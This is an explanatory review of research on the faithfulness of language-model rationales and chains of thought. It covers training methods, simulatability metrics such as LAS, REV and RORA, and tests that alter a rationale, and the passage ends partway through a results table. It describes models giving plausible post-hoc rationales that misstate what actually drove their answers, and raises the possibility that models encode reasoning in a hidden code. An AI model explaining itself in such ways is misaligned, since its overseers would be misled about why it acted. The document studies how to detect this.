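# Faithfulness of rationales produced by models trained to explain

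## What does a model trained to explain learn, and what would make its rationale faithful?

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each conditioned on the text before it. Developers can train such a model to give a *rationale*, a free-text explanation, with each answer. A single model that produces both is a *self-rationalising model*, and a rationale written before the answer is a *chain of thought*. Rationales can make answers more accurate, and they can give people who rely on the answers some account of where those answers came from. The second purpose requires more than fluent text. A rationale may be the cause of the answer, an accurate report of what did cause it, or plausible text made to fit it, and these can look identical to a reader.

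### Training on written reasons

The original method starts with a dataset in which each item has an input, the correct answer and a human-written rationale. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added such rationales to the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, a set of 570,000 sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence of a pair (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither (labelled "neutral"). One premise is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick", and its hypothesis is that the adult is walking away empty-handed. The correct label is contradiction, and the human rationale is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

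In *Explain Yourself!*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) did the same for CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and called the result CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations). One item asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, with the choices "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The rationale for the correct answer, "have fun", is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

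The crowdworkers who wrote the rationales in e-SNLI and CoS-E were shown the correct answer and asked to explain why it was right. Some did this badly. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) asked raters whether the human rationales supported the answers, and 78% of a sample from e-SNLI passed, compared with only 16% of a sample from CoS-E. One CoS-E rationale for the answer "cooties" reads "american horror comedy film directed". But even a flawless rationale in these datasets is a person's argument for an answer they were given, so it holds no information about how a model would reach that answer. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that two sentences can contradict each other for several reasons, and that a model may rely on a reason the annotator did not mention, or on a spurious correlation.

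Early systems used this material in different ways. Camburu and colleagues took an existing network that encodes the two sentences and classifies the pair, and added a decoder that writes a rationale beginning with the label. Accuracy on the test set was 83.96%, compared with 84.01% for the same network without rationales. Rajani and colleagues split the work between two models in a system they called CAGE (Commonsense Auto-Generated Explanations). A language model first learns to write CoS-E-style rationales from the question and the answer choices. A separate classifier then receives the question, the generated rationale and each choice, and picks an answer. Narang and colleagues later showed that these extra components were unnecessary. Their model, WT5, is a version of Google's text-to-text model T5. It learns to output a string such as "negative explanation: the acting was terrible"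 when the word "explain" precedes a film review, and the label alone when it doesn't. Training minimised the same loss function as for ordinary text.

Human-written rationales are expensive, so the next step was to have models write their own. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples and had it write a rationale and then an answer for every question in a training set. They kept the rationales that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on those, and repeated the cycle with the improved model. For questions the model got wrong, they added the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and asked for a rationale again. They then removed the hint from the training example, so the model appeared to have reached the answer without help. STaR scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, against 60.0% for GPT-J fine-tuned on answers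 alone.

That is a large gain, but it is little evidence that the rationales are true accounts of how the model reached its answers. STaR's filter checks only the answer. On a five-choice question, a model will be right by chance about one time in five, whatever rationale it wrote first, and the filter keeps that rationale along with the answer. The hinted items add to the problem because they train the model to present as a derivation what it composed backwards from the answer. Zelikman and colleagues, who call this step "rationalization", acknowledge both points and list filtering out bad reasoning as an unsolved problem.

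*Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023) uses a large model's rationales as extra supervision for a smaller student model. At test time, the student can output the label without writing a rationale and still use whatever it gained from training on them.

Today's reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever outputs earn a reward, does much to shape it. A well-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, from 2025. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable outcomes, followed by the release of smaller models fine-tuned on R1's outputs, some of them on about 800,000 samples. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, reports that the variant R1-Zero learned without human-written reasoning and was rewarded for the accuracy of its answers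 and the format of its output. Its training therefore neither taught it to imitate human reasons nor rewarded it for describing its own process accurately.

### Who reads what, and in which order

*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) uses a notation for these designs in which I is the input, R is the rationale and O is the output, or answer. What a model reads goes to the left of an arrow, and what it writes goes to the right, in order. In a *pipeline*, one model writes the rationale and a second model answers with that rationale as input.

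| Arrangement | Notation | What the answer is conditioned on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, answer first | I→OR | the input | WT5 |
| One model, rationale first | I→RO | the input and the rationale | STaR, reasoning models |
| Pipeline, second model sees everything | I→R; IR→O | the input and the rationale | CAGE |
| Pipeline, second model sees only the rationale | I→R; R→O | the rationale | Camburu and colleagues' "explain then predict" model |

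The third column follows from the way these models generate text. In the answer-first order, the model draws the answer from p(O given I) and then the rationale from p(R given I, O), so the answer is fixed before the rationale begins. Training on rationales may well have changed the model's parameters, and so its answers in general, but the particular rationale a reader sees had no effect on the answer above it. In the rationale-first order, the model draws the rationale from p(R given I) and then the answer from p(O given I, R), so the rationale can affect the answer but need not, because the model can still use the input directly. Only the last arrangement removes the input from the answering stage. Such a system is *faithful by construction* in the limited sense that the input can affect the answer only through the rationale. This doesn't guarantee that it keeps the accuracy gains rationales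 can bring. CAGE, which kept the input, already had mixed results, with a clear gain on the first version of CommonsenseQA and a slight loss on the harder second version.

### Plausible and faithful

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's *plausibility*, which is how convincing it is to people, from its *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it represents the process that produced the model's answer. Most later work relies on this distinction. An explanation can have either property without the other, and they give the example of a model that learns to write rationales from human examples, whose rationales may be plausible but are not guaranteed to be faithful. In another example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning.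 A plausible but unfaithful explanation would serve the judge worse than an obviously poor one.

They draw two consequences from the definition for anyone who wants to measure faithfulness. People cannot judge it by reading an explanation, since someone who already knew how the model worked would not need one. It also cannot be measured by whether the model's answers are correct, because an explanation of a wrong answer should be just as faithful as an explanation of a right one. These points rule out the most natural evaluations of the field's early years, which compared generated rationales with human ones or asked raters whether the rationales made sense. In Narang and colleagues' study, raters accepted 90% of WT5's e-SNLI rationales, more than they accepted of the human-written ones, which shows that the rationales were plausible but not whether they were faithful.

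Jacovi and Goldberg further argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation approximates a much more complicated process, so it loses information and will diverge from that process on some inputs. Finding a counterexample therefore shows little. They think it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, since a method that fails on question answering might do well enough on the sentiment of film reviews. They did not define a scale, leaving that as a challenge to others. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts their view and proposes scoring a description of a model's internal states in proportion to how many of its predictions about the model's behaviour under altered conditions come true.

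Siegel and colleagues distinguish two ways a rationale can be faithful to the process that produced the answer. *Explanatory faithfulness* requires that the rationale correctly describe what drove the answer, whether or not the rationale affected it. *Causal faithfulness* requires that the answer depend on the rationale, so that changing the rationale's content changes the answer accordingly. This is possible only if the rationale comes before the answer. WT5 and every other answer-first model therefore cannot be causally faithful, and only their explanatory faithfulness needs testing. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) adopt the same distinction in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* and work on explanatory faithfulness.

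Either kind of faithfulness can occur without the other. Suppose an answer-first model labels the stick example a contradiction because holding a stick is incompatible with empty hands, and then gives that reason. The rationale is accurate, although it had no effect on the answer. Now suppose a rationale-first model settles on an answer because of an irrelevant cue in the question, writes a plausible argument for it without mentioning the cue, and bases its final answer on the argument. Editing the argument would change the answer, but someone reading it would be wrong about why the model answered as it did. Siegel and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model uses words in its own sense, through gradual drift or as a hidden code, so that the answer depends on the text but readers can't learn why from its ordinary meaning. They recommend measuring the two kinds separately, partly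 because a capable model may solve many tasks without needing its written reasoning. In such cases, low causal faithfulness doesn't show that the rationale is inaccurate.

### Two routes from question to answer

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) distinguishes two causal paths from the input to the answer. On the *direct path*, the input affects the answer without going through the rationale, while on the *mediated path*, the input affects the rationale and the rationale affects the answer. An answer-first model has only the direct path, but a rationale-first model has both, because its attention mechanism (the part of the network that draws on earlier tokens) can reach the question as easily as the rationale when it writes the answer. The transcript doesn't show how much each path contributes in a given case. *CASE* (2026) uses the same distinction and blocks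 the direct path by masking the question from the answer tokens while the model is answering.

A rationale has *sufficiency* if it is enough to determine the answer without the input. Jia and colleagues stress that this is a property of the text, so a rationale can spell out the answer completely even when the model takes its answer from the question. They therefore add two conditions: the question should add almost nothing about the answer once the rationale is known, and disturbing the rationale should disturb the answer. The second condition is a causal claim, which only an intervention can establish.

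A rationale can still be unfaithful when the direct path from input to answer is blocked. Wiegreffe and colleagues observe that a model asked to write a rationale before any answer exists must first predict an answer implicitly, because what counts as a good rationale depends on the answer it supports. If so, the first model in a pipeline may choose an answer internally and then write a *post-hoc rationale*, one fitted to an answer reached without it, and the second model may simply recover that answer from the text. All the influence then runs along the mediated path, through the rationale, but the rationale still omits the actual grounds for the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued that a claim that a system is interpretable by its structure needs the same testing as any other explanation.

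### What the training loss rewards

None of the training methods described so far contains a term for faithfulness. Camburu and colleagues' loss for their answer-first model shows this most plainly:

L = α · L(answer) + (1 − α) · L(rationale)

L(answer) is the negative log probability that the model gives to the correct label. L(rationale) is the sum of the negative log probabilities that it gives to each word of the human rationale, given the input, the correct label and the preceding words. The weight α, between 0 and 1, balances the two losses, and a value of 0.6 was chosen.

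To use invented figures for the stick example, a model might give the correct label, contradiction, a probability of 0.30, the wrong label, neutral, 0.60, and each of the eleven words of the human rationale 0.5. Then L(answer) is 1.20, L(rationale) is 7.62, and the total is 0.6 × 1.20 + 0.4 × 7.62 = 3.77. If further training raises the probability of each word to 0.9 but leaves the label probabilities unchanged, L(rationale) drops to 1.16 and the total to 1.19. The loss has fallen by more than two thirds because the model has become much better at writing out why the pair is a contradiction, but it still gives "neutral" a higher probability than "contradiction".

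During training, the decoder receives the correct label instead of the model's own answer, so that answer does not enter into L(rationale). The decoder receives the model's predicted label only at test time. WT5 has a single loss over the whole output string, but it is also trained to produce each word of the rationale as a continuation of the correct answer.

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposes judging rationales by whether they help an observer predict the model's answers. It gives a simple example in which the correct answer is A, but the model answers B and gives a rationale that supports A. Under the usual method at the time, which measured overlap with the human rationale, this output scores better than one that defends B, even though the rationale for A is worthless as an explanation of why the model answered B. Like the training loss, overlap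 doesn't measure whether a rationale explains the model's own answer.

Making the rationale depend on the predicted answer removes the visible clash between them, but it may make matters worse for the reader, because the model then writes what people tend to write in support of that answer. Camburu and colleagues report that their model once wrongly labelled a pair neutral and then gave a rationale that was sound on its own. They concluded that the network had overlooked the words "facing the camera" in the premise. That may be right, but a decoder that had learned only what usually follows the word "neutral" could have produced the same sentence, and readers cannot tell which happened from the agreement between label and rationale.

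This is a practical worry only if answering and explaining are separable skills, and early experiments suggest that they are. Camburu and colleagues trained a network that saw only the hypothesis, never the premise. It got 66 of the first 100 test labels right because some words give the label away. "Sleeping", for instance, occurs mostly in hypotheses that contradict their premise. A similar network trained to write rationales from the hypothesis alone produced about 7 correct ones in 100. Camburu and colleagues took this as an argument for rationales, since they are much harder to fake from superficial cues. But it also means that a model that sees both sentences could take its label from the giveaway word and its rationale from actually comparing the sentences. One of the unselected outputs that Narang and colleagues print concerns a person about to bowl and a hypothesis in which a person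 is napping on a couch. WT5 answers "contradiction" and explains that nobody can do both at once. The output doesn't show whether the label came from that comparison or from the word "napping".

Two further results also suggest that a model could keep answering and explaining as separate skills without increasing its loss, though they don't show that any given model does. When Camburu and colleagues' answer-first model got the label right, its rationale was correct only about 35% of the time, although they had selected the model for label accuracy and its decoder was weak by later standards. When Narang and colleagues kept only 100 of the human rationales in WT5's e-SNLI training data, its answer accuracy stayed roughly constant, but its rationales became less similar to the human ones.

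Narang and colleagues wrote that their own method brings "only a surface-level improvement of interpretability", and that "the model could potentially just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation" instead of accurately describing how it made its decision. Wiegreffe and colleagues quote this passage and explain that a large network has enough spare parameters to learn to label and to imitate human rationales equally well without using shared information for the two tasks.

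Better annotators would not make a model's rationales faithful. Cheah and colleagues explain that no fixed set of correct examples could do so, because whether a rationale is faithful depends on what determines the decision of the particular model that gives it. The same sentence may be faithful from one model and unfaithful from another, and it can stop being faithful for a single model as training changes how that model decides.

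## Does the rationale help an observer predict the model's answer?

If a rationale conveys why a model answered as it did, someone who reads it should predict the model's answer better than someone who sees only the question. Hase and colleagues based a metric on this expectation, called *leakage-adjusted simulatability* (LAS). A model is simulatable to the extent that an observer can predict its outputs. The observer, or *simulator*, can be a person or another model, and must predict the answer the model gave, even if it is wrong.

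### From simulator accuracy to LAS

The obvious measure is the simulator's accuracy. For each item, let c(I, R) be 1 if the simulator correctly predicts the model's answer from the input I and the rationale R, and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the average of c(I, R) over all items.

A simulator can reach high accuracy without using the reasoning in the rationale. It may guess the answer from the input alone, since a competent simulator and a competent model will agree on most easy questions. Or the rationale may reveal the answer, which researchers call *label leakage*. For example, the rationale "the answer is exhaustion" would let any simulator succeed but would not explain why the model chose that answer.

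Hase and colleagues do not treat leakage as a fault in itself, because a good argument usually makes its conclusion obvious. By their estimate, human rationales leak the answer about 85% of the time in CoS-E and about 97% of the time in e-SNLI. What they wanted to isolate was the help that comes from the rationale's content. To allow for guessing, they subtract the simulator's success with the input alone, c(I). To allow for leakage, they sort the items by whether the simulator can predict the answer from the rationale alone, c(R), and give the two groups equal weight:

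gain = c(I, R) − c(I)

LAS(leaking) = average gain over the items with c(R) = 1

LAS(non-leaking) = average gain over the items with c(R) = 0

LAS = ½ · [LAS(leaking) + LAS(non-leaking)]

On a single item the gain is 1, 0 or −1. One CommonsenseQA item asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. The generated rationale is "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". The simulator correctly predicts "exhaustion" with this rationale but not from the question alone. That item leaks and scores 1. Another item asks when people buy more products. The answer is "economic boom", but the human rationale is "being able to use", which is one of the wrong options. The simulator was right until it was given this rationale, so the item scores −1.

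An example with invented numbers shows the effect of the grouping. Of 100 items, 80 leak. In those, the simulator is right 79 times with the rationale and 60 times without it, a gain of 23.75 points. In the other 20, it is right 8 times with the rationale and 12 times without it, a loss of 20 points. Over all 100 items, it improves from 72 correct to 87, a raw gain of 15 points, but LAS is only (23.75 − 20)/2, or about 1.9. The rationales looked useful mainly because most of them revealed the answer. The rest made the simulator less accurate.

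The simulator in these experiments is T5-Base, a pretrained network with 220 million parameters, which Hase and colleagues trained further on the explained model's answers. It has to predict those answers from the input and rationale together, from the input alone, and from the rationale alone, so during training they deleted the whole input or the whole rationale from randomly chosen examples. Without this step, the simulator relied too heavily on rationales, and its predictions from the input alone were worse than those of a network trained only on inputs. Using those weaker predictions as the baseline would have made rationales look more helpful than they were.

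### Scores for four designs

Hase and colleagues built four kinds of explaining system from T5 and compared their rationales with human ones. ST ("serial-task") systems use separate models for explaining and answering, while MT ("multi-task") systems use one model for both. In RE ("reasoning") systems, the model writes the rationale from the input alone, while in RA ("rationalizing") systems, it writes the rationale for a given answer. The scores are in percentage points.

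| Source of rationales | How the system works | LAS on SNLI | LAS on CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | People justify the dataset's answer | 4.31 | 14.73 |
| MT-RE | One model answers from the input and, as a separate task, writes a rationale from the input | −15.83 | −7.07 |
| MT-RA | One model answers, then writes a rationale from the input and its answer | 4.34 | −1.31 |
| ST-RE | One model writes a rationale, then another answers from the input and rationale | 0.55 | 3.76 |
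| ST-RA | One model writes a rationale for every possible answer, then another scores each answer alongside its rationale | 6.74 | 10.32 |

MT-RA is the answer-first design of Camburu and colleagues, and ST-RE is the CAGE pipeline of Rajani and colleagues. ST-RA was new, and its scores were close to those of human rationales on both datasets. The ranking bears little relation to simpler measures. The simulator predicted 99.97% of answers on SNLI with MT-RA's rationales, but nearly all of that accuracy came from the input or from leakage. BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human rationales, did not correlate with LAS.

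Models that wrote a rationale for a particular answer scored higher than their counterparts that wrote one from the input alone. Hase and colleagues report this result on both datasets and in all three training runs. The reason is clearest for MT-RE, which produces the answer and the rationale in separate passes, so the rationale can support a different answer. Its low scores came from non-leaking rationales, which tended to mislead the simulator. ST-RE's weakness was that its rationales leaked mostly on items where the simulator could already guess the answer from the input.

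This result is awkward for faithfulness because the score rose when the model wrote rationales to fit a given answer, which is what makes a rationale post-hoc. In ST-RA, the model writes a rationale for each of the three possible answers, and the reader sees the one for whichever answer the second model picks. Those rationales may help an observer as much as human ones do, but the model that wrote them would have produced a rationale for either of the other answers just as readily.

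### Checking the simulator against people

Hase and colleagues tested how well T5 stands in for a human observer. Three of them acted as simulators on 600 items, predicting each answer from the input, from the rationale and from both. They gave 1,800 responses in total, and no one saw the same item twice. Their judgements of which rationales leaked the answer had a rank correlation of 0.53 with T5's, but the correlation for the gain on individual items was only 0.29. Of the 159 items on which T5 gained from the rationale, the human simulators gained on 50, lost on 5 and were unaffected on 104, often because a person could already predict the answer from the input. People were also better at predicting human answers and T5 at predicting model answers, by 12.83 points on average. An average over thousands of items can be reliable despite this much disagreement, but a single item's score is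 weak evidence of whether its rationale would help a person.

They also collected 902 sets of ratings from crowdworkers, who judged on a five-point scale how well each rationale explained the answer. LAS did not predict these ratings. The best predictor was whether T5 could guess the answer from the rationale alone. In a regression, ratings were 0.21 points higher on CommonsenseQA and 0.27 points higher on SNLI when it could, even though workers had been told to give low ratings to rationales that merely repeated the answer. The raters were not necessarily wrong, since good arguments tend to reveal their conclusions. But a high rating partly reflects how obvious the rationale makes the answer, and any post-hoc rationale can make the answer obvious.

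### Accuracy, and training for the metric

Producing rationales did not significantly change accuracy in these experiments. T5 trained on answers alone scored 88.14% on SNLI and 68.84% on CommonsenseQA. The largest changes among the four designs were drops of 0.47 points on SNLI and 2.10 on CommonsenseQA, both for ST-RE, and neither was statistically significant. Hase and colleagues take this as evidence that models can explain their answers without losing accuracy, but also that they struggle to learn from human rationales. The gain that Rajani and colleagues had reported for CAGE did not reappear when the same design used T5.

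Since ordinary training has no term for helping an observer, they then added one. In what they describe as a multi-agent game, the explaining model and the simulator train together, and the explaining model earns a reward for each rationale:

reward = α · p(answer given I, R) − (1 − α) · p(answer given R)

The simulator produces both probabilities. The first term favours rationales that help the simulator, and the second penalises those that give the answer away without the input. With α at 0.8, the value chosen for CommonsenseQA, a rationale that only restates the answer would receive a reward of 0.8 × 0.99 − 0.2 × 0.99, or 0.59, if it produced a probability of 0.99 both with and without the input. A rationale that produced 0.95 with the input but only 0.40 without it would receive 0.68. The reward gives the model no incentive to make its answers themselves predictable.

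A rationale consists of discrete words, which blocks the usual calculation of gradients. Hase and colleagues tried a smooth approximation and, separately, reinforcement learning. The approximation reduced leakage for MT-RA on CommonsenseQA from 85.58% to 75.21% and raised its LAS from −1.31 to 3.08. Only one of the four changes in LAS was statistically significant, the rise for MT-RE on SNLI from −15.83 to −10.08. Even that improvement is doubtful, because two more runs of ordinary training with different random seeds gave MT-RE higher scores of −5.55 and −4.66. Reinforcement learning was unstable and lowered MT-RA's scores on both datasets. None of the changes in accuracy was significant.

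### What a high score leaves open

LAS measures how much a rationale reveals about which answer the model gave, and a persuasive invented rationale can reveal this just as an accurate one can. A high score therefore does not show that the rationale helped produce the answer, or that the stated reason was the real one. MT-RA answers before it gives a rationale, so its rationales play no part in producing the answers, yet its SNLI score matches that of human rationales. WT5's explanation that nobody can bowl and nap at once leads an observer to predict "contradiction" however the model reached that label.

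A low score also does not necessarily mean that the rationale is inaccurate. When the simulator can already predict the answer from the input alone, even an accurate rationale can only produce a zero or negative gain. Hase and colleagues therefore warn against comparing scores across datasets of different difficulty.

The score also depends on the choice of simulator. Replacing T5 with another pretrained network, RoBERTa-Large, lowered the LAS of the human rationales on SNLI from 4.31 to −1.09, even though the rationales and answers were the same. Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) object in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* that if faithfulness is a relation between a rationale and the model it explains, replacing the simulator, a third party, should not change it.

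Grouping rationales by leakage causes further problems. The yes/no leakage label depends on whether one guess by the simulator was correct, so in a three-choice task even an empty rationale will count as leaking about a third of the time. Using more groups makes little difference. When Hase and colleagues replaced the two groups with up to 100 levels of leakage, the scores typically moved by less than a point. Weighting the groups equally is a more serious problem when one group is very small. If 97% of rationales leak, the remaining 3% determine half the score, and each non-leaking item counts about 32 times as much as a leaking one. This makes some estimates very imprecise, such as MT-RA's score of 2.70 on the SNLI development set, which had a 95% margin of ±8.59. If every rationale leaks, LAS is undefined because there is no second group to average.

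In *FRAME*, Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) devised sanity checks for the gain on which LAS is built, without LAS's grouping by leakage. They used the model's answer as a reference "rationale", reasoning that nothing could be more consistent with the answer. A sound metric should give this reference the highest score, respond to changes in its meaning but not its wording, and score it about equally whether or not the explained model is accurate. None of the existing metrics met all three requirements.

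On e-SNLI, showing the answer to a pretrained simulator like the one used for LAS produced a gain of only 9.10 points, because the simulator could already predict most answers from the input. The gain was 54.77 points for a simulator that started from random weights and so had no prior knowledge of language. The pretrained simulator's scores also differed by 32.97 points between items the explained model got right and items it got wrong, compared with 1.85 points for the randomly initialized one. Chan and colleagues repeated the comparison with people by shifting every letter of 50 CoS-E items by one place in the alphabet ("hello" became "ifmmp"), so that annotators had to learn patterns without the help of English. The gain from seeing the answer rose from 51.6 to 71.6 points.

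Their ideal rationale is the kind of leak that LAS tries to discount. They acknowledge that the answer alone reveals very little about how a model reasoned, and conclude that consistency between rationale and answer cannot capture faithfulness. They also raise a problem that applies to LAS. The simulator has to be a different model from the one it simulates, since otherwise it would predict every answer perfectly from the input. Treating its gains as evidence of faithfulness therefore assumes that the two models reason alike, and nobody knows how to train a simulator that would justify that assumption.

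Sia and colleagues tested LAS on deliberately degraded rationales. Using a version of e-SNLI in which a photograph replaces the premise, they trained a model to write rationales from the photograph, the hypothesis and the label, then withheld all but one of these inputs. LAS rose from 0.047 with all the inputs to 0.068 with only the label (on a scale where 1 is 100 points), even though a rationale written from the label alone cannot refer to anything specific in the item and should score much lower. Scores fell below zero when the model saw only the photograph or only the hypothesis. Consistent with the rest of the evidence, the score depended more on whether the model saw the label than on whether it saw the photograph or hypothesis.

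### Measures that resist leakage

The grouping in LAS stops leaking rationales from dominating the score just because there are many of them, but they still get full credit within their own group. If the simulator is right 70% of the time from the input alone, rationales that simply state the answer can add 30 points to its accuracy in that group. Two later metrics are designed to exclude this gain.

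Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, start from what they call a vacuous rationale, which merely joins the question and answer into a statement. For the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh, it is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They measure how much a real rationale, r, adds to the vacuous one, b:

REV = log p(answer given r, b) − log p(answer given b)

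The two probabilities come from separate T5 models, trained on correct answers and human rationales. If the vacuous statement gives the answer a probability of 0.60, a rationale that raises it to 0.90 scores log(0.90/0.60), or 0.41, using natural logarithms. A rationale that leaves the probability unchanged scores 0, and one that lowers it to 0.30 scores −0.69.

On ECQA, a set of better human rationales for CommonsenseQA, vacuous statements received high LAS scores and low REV scores. Chen and colleagues also asked crowdworkers how much information rationales added for 230 of the questions. The crowdworkers rated an answer-first model's rationales above those of a rationale-first model. REV ranked the two models in the same order, while LAS ranked them in the opposite order. When the researchers added noise to the explained model's input, so that its rationales degenerated, LAS scores changed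 less than REV scores. They suggest that the LAS simulator had learned to predict answers from the degenerate rationales too, because it was trained on the model's own answers and rationales.

REV needs the vacuous statement to leave some doubt about the answer, and on yes/no questions it may leave none. In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) therefore try to make the evaluator ignore leaking words. They first train a small model to guess the answer from the rationale alone and trace which words it relies on. The model is too simple to follow an argument, so those words probably leak the answer. A second model creates several versions of each rationale by rewriting the suspect words to suit each possible answer. The evaluator then trains on all the versions, with a penalty for using anything that helps predict the answer in one version but not in another. The RORA score is the log probability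 that this evaluator gives to the answer, minus the log probability from a model that sees only the question.

The metrics were tested on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several steps of reasoning. The scales differ, so only values within the same column can be meaningfully compared.

| Rationale | LAS | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts supplied by people | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
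| The same facts followed by the answer | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer joined into a statement | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

LAS scored the empty restatement above the human facts, and REV scored the bare answer highest. Only RORA scored both sets of facts high and both kinds of restatement low. On ECQA, LAS again scored the bare answer (0.506) above human rationales (0.365). Jiang and colleagues also found that scores for individual rationales correlated with human ratings at 0.36 for RORA and 0.05 for REV.

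REV and RORA are better measures of how much an argument contributes, but they are further than LAS from measuring faithfulness. The LAS simulator at least learns from the explained model's own answers, whereas the REV and RORA evaluators learn from correct answers. They therefore measure how well a rationale supports an answer, regardless of how the explained model works. Chen and colleagues encountered this problem when they scored chains of thought from GPT-3 and LaMDA, two large models of the time. The average scores were similar, at 0.92 and 0.99, although GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA 59%. Within each model, rationales for wrong answers scored about as well as those for right ones. The models were giving informative support for whatever they answered, which is compatible with both faithful reasoning and skilled rationalisation.

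### Simulatability in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still use simulatability but handle leakage in other ways. *Believing without Seeing* (2025), on models that answer questions about images, takes the concept from Hase and colleagues but masks every direct mention of the answer and tests whether the remaining text logically supports it. *WeNLEX* (2026), on chest X-rays, separately reports how well an observer model recovers the diagnosis from the rationale, from the image and from both. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the plain gain in accuracy, but it avoids free-text rationales because they could leak the answer and instead uses explanations that pick out parts of the input. Others have the simulator predict the model's answer to a changed input, which a rationale for the original answer cannot simply state. These include *Not All Explanations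 Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which also normalises the gain. None of these papers uses the LAS average, including the one co-written by Hase, who was first author on LAS.

The two flaws that prompted LAS have returned in a stronger form, because the usual simulator is now a large language model that can do the task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) showed such simulators examples of a classifier's behaviour with explanations, then had them predict its answers on new texts. The classifier was wrong on half of these texts by design, so a simulator that always answered correctly would score 0.5. On several datasets, a simulator that had seen no examples or explanations scored above 0.7,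 so it was reproducing many of the classifier's mistakes just by attempting the task. No kind of explanation changed its predictions much. The clearest gains came on a dataset of easily confused emotions, where the simulator could not rely on its own ability.

Hiding the class names prevents the simulator from solving the task directly, but it reintroduces leakage. Poché and colleagues replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0" and then added a dummy explanation that only named the hidden class. The dummy outscored every genuine method they compared it with, all of which describe concepts inside the classifier. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did no extended reasoning. Stronger ones might make better use of explanations, though they would also be better at solving the task unaided. Poché and colleagues recommend including a dummy explanation in any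 such comparison and testing on plenty of items that the explained model gets wrong.

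## Does the answer change when the rationale is changed?

Simulatability shows what an observer can predict from a rationale, but whether the model used the rationale is a causal question. To test this, researchers keep the question fixed, alter the rationale and have the model answer again from the altered text. An answer that changes in line with the alteration is evidence of causal faithfulness.

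### Five ways to alter a rationale

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen et al., 2023) introduced four ways to alter a rationale, and later work has kept them. In one of the paper's questions, 30% of an invented population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model has to find the percentage of the whole population that has at least four. In its rationale, it multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 and gets 7.2%, choice D.

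The simplest change is to cut the rationale short and ask for the answer immediately. If the model answers 7.2% before the text reaches the multiplication, the rest of the text was unnecessary, and the rationale may be post-hoc. If the answer keeps changing until the last sentences, the model was still computing it while writing the rationale.

In a second alteration, Lanham and colleagues had another model introduce a mistake into one sentence of the rationale, then let the original model continue from there. In the television example, 24% became 20%, the continuation arrived at 6%, and the model chose 4.67%, although another option, 7.2%, was slightly closer to 6%. An answer that follows the mistake shows that the model was using the text, but an unchanged answer is ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the text or noticed the error.

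Paraphrasing a rationale preserves its meaning, so the answer should not change. If rewording alone changes answers or lowers accuracy, the wording may carry information that a human reader can't see.

Lanham and colleagues replaced whole rationales with filler, using strings of dots of various lengths, to test whether the extra tokens help by giving the model more computation before it answers. If dots raise accuracy as much as real rationales do, the gain comes from computation that the text doesn't show. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) instead uses a single "..." and counts the original rationale as faithful if replacing it changes the answer.

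The last alteration replaces the rationale with one that supports a different answer. This allows the most specific prediction, since a model that relies on the rationale should give that answer. Disruption alone might also change the model's answer, but it would not reliably change it to the one the new rationale supports.

All five tests can count changed answers or measure changes in probability. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures changes in probability. If an alteration lowers the probability of the original answer from 0.95 to 0.55, the answer stays the same, but the score records the 0.40 drop.

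### The first measurements

Lanham and colleagues tested an assistant model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tests, sampling 100 rationales per question. A typical rationale had about four sentences. They summarised each test by an "area over the curve", roughly the share of answers that differ from the original, averaged over all the points where they cut the text or inserted a mistake. A value of 0 means that the alterations never changed the answer.

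| Test | Cut short | Mistake inserted | Accuracy without rationale | Accuracy with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
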